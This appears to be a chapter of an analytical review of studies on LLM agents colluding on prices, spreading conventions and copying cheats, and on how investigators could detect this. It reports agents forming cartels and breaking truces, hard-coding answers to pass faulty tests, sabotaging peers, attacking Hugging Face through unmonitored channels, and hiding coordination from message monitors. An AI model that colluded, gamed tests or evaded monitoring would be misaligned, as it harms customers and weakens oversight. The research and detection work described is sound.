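Later models formed a price agreement, and one of them broke it. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced Sol's profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 but gave it a chance to take its rivals' customers.

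TechRepublic reported in *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed that the agents set minimum prices and divide products among themselves.

The design of the contest may have encouraged betrayal. In an earlier Arena test, agents were warned that the less profitable ones would be shut down after a year, according to *Andon Labs*, a third-party profile of the company. Such an agent needs to earn more than its rivals, which it can't do in a cartel that gives everyone equal profits. A fixed end date also weakens the threat of punishment for breaking an agreement. If the later tests used similar instructions, their broken truces are weak evidence of how agents would behave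 when their owners only want a steady profit.

Nothing forced Sol to keep its promise. By contrast, according to the European Commission, the Sterling Lads had a rule against exploiting one another. Trader A gave some helpers a reason to stick to the plan by offering them trades.

### Obedience and role-play

An agent told to maximise profit may fix prices because it is doing its job. This explanation is especially plausible for the auction, where the instructions described the agent as purely "an execution algorithm" and told it that another system handled risk checks. But none of the instructions in these experiments asked for a cartel, and firms that tell human managers to increase profits still expect them to obey the law.

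The best evidence on this objection comes from experiments that changed the instructions. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a secret tool in two games: a bluffing card game, and a game in which agents collected apples and had to keep a shared river clean so that more would grow. The tool was either a private channel with one other player or private hints on strategy. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and agents could refuse it without penalty.

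Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The researchers then removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, and repeated the offers:

| Model | Private channel, with instruction | Private channel, without | Private hints, with instruction | Private hints, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
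| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction explains much of what two of the models did, but the other eight did not change their answers.

However, accepting an unfair tool is weak evidence that a model is inclined to cheat. The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted fair ones, which were available to every player, at least 95 per cent of the time, so they may accept almost anything useful. Qwen2.5-72B was the only model that accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds.

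Even these refusals depended on wording. When the researchers described the same secret tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent of the time. An agent that refuses something labelled as cheating may agree to it under a blander name. In one run, Fable 5 supplied such a name itself. It called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

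A model that accepted the hints could form an alliance only if its chosen partner agreed. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude in at least 95 per cent of the cases where they accepted. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers and 5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. Claude's refusals protected the other players only because the two models kept choosing it as their partner.

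Zeng and Rudzicz used four small models to test what happened once agents had formed alliances. The allies coordinated against the other players and opened up lasting gaps in the scores. Agents given hints were following advice, since the hints for the card game told them not to challenge their partner's bluffs. The private channel is the fairer test of collusion, because the agents wrote its messages themselves.

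Fable 5 also knew that it was in a simulation. It considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it might treat real customers better. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so it evidently did not think everything was permissible in a simulation. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the acts that are easiest to detect, but cautions against reading much into one evaluation.

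Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues tried it on two GPT-5-mini agents that could not communicate. The instruction lowered the average price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1.00. A competitive market would have produced 1.47, so the agents gave up nearly all their profit, and few firms would keep using them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also included GPT-5 Mini in their study, but their firms chose how much to sell instead of a price. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that study, but outside enforcement did.

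### High prices without messages

Before language models were used for pricing, other programs had already learned to keep prices high without communicating. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which price earns most in each situation. When a rival cut its price, their programs punished it and then returned to the high price, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

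Fish and colleagues (2024) replaced these programs with two GPT-4 agents. As Lee describes the experiment, the agents played for 300 rounds and were told to maximise long-run profit, using a table of recent results and short notes they had written to themselves. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and they often expressed concern about price wars in their notes. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

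Anthropic found something similar in its pricing game. When it removed the private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion, but rivals selling the same product also charge identical prices when they compete hard, because a seller who charged more would have no customers. Identical prices are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic did not say how high the prices were.

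Lee's experiment of September 2026 does give price levels. Four sellers played for 200 rounds with no way to communicate, each run by a low-cost model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit and didn't mention rivals' strategies. Lee measured the outcome with an index that is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. Over 20 runs, markets with four copies of one model had these averages:

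| Model | Index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05, so Claude agents captured most of the available gain without communicating, and messages could add little. GPT agents earned less than competing firms would have, but only because they set prices so high that they lost too many sales, which also left their customers worse off than under a cartel.

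Sellers running on the same model also chose the same opening price without any signal. Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases and Gemini sellers at exactly 3.00. Near copies would be expected to do this, but they can also make the same mistake. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

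The threat of punishment probably did not hold these prices up. After round 30, when a rival undercut Gemini sellers, they lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time. Unlike the Q-learning programs, they mostly stopped reacting. Prices stayed high largely because few sellers tested whether a price cut would be profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but a newcomer should be able to bring prices down more easily in a market like this than in one where a cartel retaliates.

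### Adding more sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in the same kind of market, again without messages. They used an open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and told each agent to value the next round at 0.95 of the current one. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Markets with two agents settled on a common price after 195 rounds on average, those with three after 208 and those with four after 542, but markets with five never did.

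The researchers concluded that more sellers break up collusion, because the price was 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents but only 3 per cent above it with five. But they measured every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers mean a lower competitive price, which Lee calculates as 1.33 for four. Solving the same demand formula for each number of sellers changes the picture:

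| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise reported | Rise over the right competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Extra sellers weakened collusion in this experiment but did not end it. Three agents reached the full monopoly price, while five agents still charged about 15 per cent more than competing firms would. The gap with five agents may be larger, because that figure is based on the lowest price in the final round.

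Five agents failed to reach an agreement, and their written reasoning suggests that each worried about the others undercutting it. Impatience does not explain the failure. Even with identical products, five sellers need a discount factor (the weight placed on future profits) of only 0.8 to make an agreement worth keeping, and these agents had been told to use 0.95.

Communication may matter most in larger groups. Five agents that could not communicate did not settle on a price in 1,000 rounds, whereas Anthropic's agents, which could, agreed on minimum prices by round 3 in groups of three to eight. The two experiments used different markets and possibly very different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would compare prices in the same large groups with and without a communication channel.

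### Does variety prevent collusion?

Real competitors will often use different models, instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues argue that such differences make collusion fragile, and tested several of them on pairs of sellers:

| Pair of agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one caring only about the current round | 10% |
| Two caring only about the current round | About 0% |
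| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| One language model, one fixed Q-learning program | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| One 32-billion-parameter model, one with 14 billion | 21% |

The patience result supports their argument less than it seems. Two patient agents raised the price by 22 per cent and two impatient ones did not raise it at all. The mixed pair raised it by 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent average of the two matching pairs. Replacing a patient agent with an impatient one therefore lowered the price, but the difference between the agents had hardly any effect of its own. With GPT-5-mini, the mixed pair's price was well above the average of the matching pairs.

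The data result has a similar gap. The researchers did not test two agents that both lacked data on their rival's prices, so the low price may come from the missing data itself rather than from one agent having more data than the other. In the run they describe in detail, the agent without the data kept its price at 1.60 and did not follow its rival's attempts to go higher. The rival then settled at 1.55 to win more customers.

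Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had almost no effect on the price, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle on a price. The larger model set a fairly steady price early, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

Lee's study is a better test of the effect of mixing models because it compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models. In the first six markets below, two models ran two sellers each. In the last, four models ran one seller each.

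| Models in the market | Index | Average of the single-model markets | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

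Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market that mixed Gemini and Claude was the most collusive in the experiment, which Lee attributes to Gemini's high opening price. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds, and then both models largely stopped changing them, so prices that started higher stayed higher.

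The market with all four models was much less collusive, and its customers did almost as well as they would have under competition. This is the strongest evidence that a variety of models reduces collusion, but it is not conclusive. Lee made seven comparisons, which raises the odds that one will look impressive by chance. With a correction for this, the result passed one statistical test but failed the main one. The other six also failed the main test, and the effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of runs collected on consecutive days.

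In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers held prices up but gained less. They charged 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, and the six-cent difference gave DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87 and Gemini sellers 0.59. Lee points out that an authority looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that had gained relatively little, and that the firm that had gained most might never have raised its price.

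These rankings will soon be out of date, because Lee used the cheapest version of each model with as little reasoning as possible. The markets were also much simpler than real ones, with no new competitors, changing costs or customers who complain.

The evidence from real markets is about older pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, and Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. But the two stations may not have used the same software, and in Lee's mixed markets, different models kept prices high together.

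## Do norms spread through populations of AI agents?

In Lee's pricing experiment, every seller that ran on Claude opened at 2.50, although none had seen another's price. An observer who knew only the prices might have thought the sellers were following a norm. At least three processes can make agents act alike, and each needs its own test:

| Process | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
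| Sharing a model | Near copies make the same choice in the same situation | Run the agents separately and see whether they still match |
| Copying | An agent does what it has seen others do | Vary at random what the agent sees others do |
| Enforcement | Agents criticise, report or punish those who break a rule | See whether they do so, and whether the others then comply |

Researchers have found plenty of shared habits and copying among AI agents, but very little enforcement. When agents behave alike because they share a model, nothing has spread, since each would have done the same alone. Copying is a form of spread, but an agent may copy a practice only because it works. Enforcement comes closest to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it gives agents a reason to believe that others think they ought to conform.

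### Matching without contact

Agents that share a model may make the same choices without copying one another. In August 2026 Anthropic described 30 agents that began building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They probably hadn't copied one another, since an agent that saw the name would have had a reason to pick a different one. In a writing exercise, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs presumably couldn't read one another's work, so the match must have come from the model they shared.

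Anthropic saw agents defect simultaneously in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This case is harder to classify because the agents could talk, so defection may have spread between them. But copies of one model would also defect together if each worked out the same plan separately, which is the simpler explanation.

In another experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and voted for one. The facts that all of them knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one member knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. About 85 per cent of groups voted for the better option with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent did with the other models, which is worse than chance.

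The experiment is better evidence that discussion failed to correct the group than that it led agents to copy one another. Every agent started with evidence that favoured the worse option, so all four would probably have made the same mistake without any discussion. Anthropic sees the mistake as a failure to weigh a lone dissenter against an apparent consensus, which would be a kind of copying.

### The naming game

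The best-known experiment on copying is Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. It used 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random. Each saw ten letters in its own random order and a record of the choices and points from its last five turns. The two then chose letters without seeing each other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

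The instructions didn't mention a population, and agents earned nothing for group-wide agreement. Early pairs rarely chose the same letter, but with three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter by round 15. Each agent gets a turn or two per round on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 also converged.

Agents mostly repeated a choice that matched their partner's and copied their partner after a mismatch. Choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99.4 per cent of first matches and switched after 97.3 per cent of first mismatches.

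That rule alone would make either letter equally likely to win, but one letter won much more often. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so testing a single new agent would not have revealed a bias. By their third turn they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were mirror images. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents therefore played M slightly more often, which made later agents more likely to match on M.

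These conventions are not yet norms. An agent matches its partner because matching pays, whether or not anyone would disapprove of a mismatch.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other one. Most of the population kept its old letter unless the number of these agents passed a threshold, in which case everyone switched. The threshold ranged from 2 per cent of the population (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter even when no such agents were introduced. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

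In these experiments any agent could meet any other, whereas real agents will usually deal with some more than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using response patterns that earlier researchers had recorded from four models. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median thresholds were:

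| Where the committed agents sit | Share needed | Agents out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In the best-connected positions | 3% | 300 |
| At random | 16% | 1,600 |
| In the least-connected positions | 35% | 3,500 |

For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networks than in populations where everyone could meet, so the earlier experiments may overstate how stable conventions are. Lord Libor held a well-connected position in the yen market.

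### Were the agents repeating what they had read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that research on such games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may have reproduced a known result. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it, though they were worse at predicting that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that repeating a letter was trivial, because the program favoured the last letter that had matched.

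*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the original researchers, argues that a population would never agree if agents simply stuck with the first letter that worked, because different pairs would stick with different letters. It adds that knowing the game neither tells an agent which letter to choose nor explains how a few stubborn agents can overturn a settled choice. The reply defends the findings on group bias and tipping points well, but its defence of convergence is weaker, because agents could converge by following a simple rule learned from anywhere.

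The reply also reports that every model tested, when asked, answered that it was playing against one partner. If the models didn't know they were in a group, they could hardly have had beliefs about what the group approved of.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) replicated the experiment with 12 smaller open models and saw conventions form in ten of them. But with five models, every pair matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the list in the same order, so the apparent convention was a habit they shared from the start. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, these five populations took 75 to 129 interactions to converge instead of about 50, and all still settled on the same name. The agents now had to negotiate, though a shared preference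 for that name helped them agree.

The original experiment shuffled its lists, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Bin Tareaf also measured tipping points in seven models, and none fell in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Five needed 30 per cent or more. The other two tipped at 20 per cent, but in a population of 24 that is about one agent short of 25 per cent.

### Following a majority without being paid to

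Agents in the naming game earn points by matching, so copying may just be good strategy. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the reward. They told an agent which of two opinions each other member of its group held, asked which it supported, and then moved on to another agent. The agents had no memory of earlier turns. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose opinion A closely followed one formula:

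P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is A's lead over B as a share of the group, from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A. h is the agent's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the group supports B, it chooses A only 12 per cent of the time. A group that starts with a large majority for B can therefore keep one of more than 95 per cent, even though every member leans slightly towards A.

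Conditions like these held for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3, a Google model, and for about 30 per cent with ChatGPT. In one test, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents, and the group switched sides. It did not switch back after the stubborn agents were removed. This is clear evidence of copying, because the agents had nothing to gain from agreeing. On renewable energy, where Gemma's own leaning was strong, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

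### Does cheating spread?

In the second half of 2026, several teams tested whether agents also copy misconduct. Most of them studied cheating on programming tests.

In 17 experiments, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' code. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with these results:

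| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of record, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is very large. Five other commercial models took part, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

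Vaid suggests that the acceptance acted as permission, much as a group's approval does for people. Some of the controls point to a less social explanation. All 84 agents used the cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 used it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A message from the cheater recommending the approach made no difference. When agents saw no cheat, adding one sentence saying that the system accepted code which passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 to 30 of 68 agents. The agents seem to have been influenced more by having a method that worked, and by what the checking system would accept, than by what their teammates thought.

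Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether agents cheated depended at least as much on the task as on their neighbours.

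### Passing on the excuse

Agents in Vaid's experiments could copy a method. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, removed that possibility by giving the three agents in each team different tasks. A scripted fourth member wrote that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", wrote that it had reported its faulty test honestly, or kept silent. The researchers assigned these scripts at random to 420 teams. The figures are the percentages of agents that cheated:

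| Model | Honest peer | Silent peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | 78 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73 | 78 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 73 | 83 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The peer made a large difference only to DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message, because it finished as soon as its code passed the tests. "Cheating" is a slightly harsh word here, because the instructions forbade agents to edit the tests but didn't explicitly forbid code that simply returned the expected answer.

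Among agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent excused it as normal practice after reading the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4 per cent when the peer was silent. They often turned "everyone does it" into a rule of their own group. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". This is the closest these experiments come to showing an agent acting on a belief about a norm, though the agent may have been looking for a justification. The two AI judges that classified the excuses also agreed only moderately after correcting for chance.

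Cheating can also outlast the agent that started it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they tampered with tests, then showed those models' code to 14 other models as examples. After ten examples from one source model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. With examples from a second source model, which used a different trick, Opus 4.7's rate was 19 per cent. Control source models that had skipped part of the training passed on almost no cheating.

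The team then built chains in which each agent learned only from the one before. On hard tasks, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had gone. In one set of chains, cheating grew, and justifications for it in the code became more common and more persuasive. Ashforth and Anand described something similar in companies. On the full set of tasks, though, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating.

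These studies disagree about which models are most at risk. Opus 4.7 copied readily, but Opus 5.5 didn't copy at all. GPT-5.5 resisted, though several other OpenAI models didn't. The results are also weak evidence about fraud or price fixing, because the prompts involve cheating on a programming test and don't mention a victim.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas, rather than methods, spread between agents. The researchers gave one agent in a team of six a cause to promote, using wording they had refined over many rounds to make it spread. Advocacy for whales spread more easily than a call for AI to dominate humans. Three models took up the call for domination, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers call the risk "real but currently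 limited".

### Do agents enforce rules on one another?

In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 332 agents read the cheater's confession. None expressed agreement in the team chat, and only two, both running Claude Opus 5.5, told the cheater to own up. Claude agents mentioned the cheating in about 90 per cent of their final reports to the user, while the other models did so in at most 20 per cent. The Claude agents were upholding the user's rule, mostly by complaining to the user instead of to the agent that broke it.

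Agents are less likely to copy a cheat when a teammate objects. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did if an honest teammate had also posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. The experimenters arranged the warnings, though, so this doesn't show that agents would object unprompted. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and in that case 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

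Bin Tareaf gave four agents 20 points each per round, which they could contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone. In some runs, an agent could also punish another by spending one point to take three from it. This option raises contributions among people, but it didn't among the agents. With a typical model, at least one agent punished another in nearly every run, yet final contributions fell significantly when punishment was available in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. They fell furthest in the models that punished most.

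Anthropic saw something closer to a norm when it gave three agents conflicting orders for the same software. The agents sabotaged one another, but in many runs some of them later apologised and agreed to a truce. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". But an apology from a language model is weaker evidence of a norm than one from a currency dealer, because the model was trained on many human apologies and may produce one whenever a conflict is discovered.

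### When many agents fail at once

A fault can do great damage without spreading if every agent already has it. Anthropic asked agents to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that correlated failures make some kinds of misbehaviour more dangerous than they look. Anderson considers agents that have no lasting harmful goal but behave badly in certain situations. If one misbehaves, others in the same situation probably will too. They may pick up the behaviour from one another, or something in a shared environment, such as a website or a codebase, may trigger it in each of them separately. In the second case, investigators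 who looked for messages between the agents would find nothing.

Anderson's main example is a July 2026 incident. According to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the incident as cultural transmission, partly because later agents accepted an early agent's mistaken belief about how the test was scored. A shared mistake suggests transmission because agents are less likely to arrive independently at the same wrong belief than at the same right one, though copies of one model might make the same mistake independently.

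Anderson is more cautious about how strong the influence was. Probably only agents already looking for ways to cheat would have found the shared message board, so the agents that used it may have been misbehaving anyway. Unlike Dimmock and colleagues' study of mergers, the incident had no control group that could rule this out.

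## Would the methods that exposed the banks expose colluding agents?

Messages supplied most of the proof against the banks. Reading agents' messages is probably also the best way to catch them colluding, if someone keeps the messages and lets investigators see them. Screens and leniency are less effective against agents. Researchers can also look inside a model, which nobody could do with a trader, but so far their detectors are better at recognising when a model has been told to collude than when it has decided to. Even well-documented collusion may not be an offence, because agents can keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them.

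### Keeping the messages

An AI agent writes down much more than a trader does. Its instructions, messages and commands to other software are all text, and many agents also keep notes. An operator can store all of this, including the kind of exchange that traders could have in person without leaving a record.

But a log helps only if the operator keeps it. Trading firms must record relevant messages, whereas a shop that lets an agent set its prices may be free to delete the agent's messages. A log also covers only the channels the operator knows about. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents built channels that nobody had intended or was monitoring, according to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026).

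If the operator also keeps the exact model and everything it read, investigators can rerun the agent with one message removed. To use invented numbers, if an agent charged $2 in 95 of 100 reruns when it saw a rival's proposal, but in only 10 of 100 when it didn't, the proposal clearly influenced the price. No court could run that test on a LIBOR submitter. Rose and colleagues include a similar condition in their strictest definition of collusion, but use a looser one in practice because researchers can't always rerun the agents.

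Colluding agents don't always mention the collusion in their messages. Rose and colleagues examined another team's experiment in which agents colluded in 229 episodes but put their coordination into words in only two. More generally, models' messages and visible reasoning are becoming a less reliable guide to what the models are doing.

### Measuring what collusion costs a team

A screen needs a baseline, such as the price that honest competition would produce. Researchers who design a market can calculate that price, but in a real market nobody knows it, just as outsiders didn't know the banks' true borrowing costs.

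Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, avoid this problem by studying agents that are supposed to cooperate on a task with a best possible result that the researchers can calculate. They count some of the agents as colluding if their choices lower the whole team's result by at least a chosen amount, Δ:

F(best) − F(actual) ≥ Δ

F is the team's score. When the best result is hard to calculate, the team's result without collusion can stand in for it.

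Suppose four agents divide up a set of jobs, and the best division earns the team 40 points. Two of them use a private channel to claim the easy jobs, and the team earns 34, a loss of 6 points. The pair counts as colluding if the threshold Δ is 6 or less. But a careless team could also lose 6 points, so the researchers check who bore the loss. For each agent, they calculate how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If the results are 0 and 1 for the pair and 3 and 4 for the other two, the pair averages 0.5 and the others average 3.5, so the pair's advantage is 3 points.

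The researchers tested 19 models on tasks such as assigning software jobs, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In the others, two agents also had a private channel, and in some of those runs the pair had instructions to maximise their joint reward. An AI judge separately read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

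| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this, because a count at least that high would occur about one time in three even if the private channel made no difference. The channel also gave the pair more room to plan, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one example, an agent used the channel to claim a job that suited it and suggested that the pair avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

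The results are better evidence that investigators should compare messages with actions. The models with the most suspicious messages were not generally the ones that gained the largest advantage, and some agents planned to collude but acted honestly. Farr's promises to Trader A had a similar weakness as evidence.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a market. In the earlier example of three drink sellers, the sellers earn the most as a group when they all charge 2 dollars, so a cartel gets a perfect score if F counts only their profits. Adding the customers' savings to F doesn't help, because the total is 120 dollars whether the sellers gain all of it at a price of 2 dollars or the customers gain all of it at 1 dollar. An investigator has to measure the customers' loss separately, which requires knowing the competitive price.

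The CMA, Britain's competition authority, is looking for algorithmic collusion anyway and uses AI in its screening, but it treats the results as one part of the evidence (*AI and collusion*, 2026). That caution is sensible because most flags will be wrong if collusion is rare.

### Looking inside the model

A language model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues trained probes to recognise collusion and tested them on a set of tasks called NARCBench.

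In the main task, four agents sit on a committee and vote for one of two options. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios once with honest agents and once with colluders, who had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards a particular option. The probe gave each agent a suspicion score, and another rule combined the four scores. One rule took the highest score. Another, designed for two colluders, compared the two highest scores with the two lowest:

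S = ½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄)

With invented scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, S is 2.5. With scores of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, the highest score is the same but S is only 0.2. The second rule would therefore ignore a topic that made every agent look suspicious.

The researchers then applied probes trained only on committees to a blackjack game in which two agents colluded without saying so openly. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best rule reached 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four open models. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts and caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

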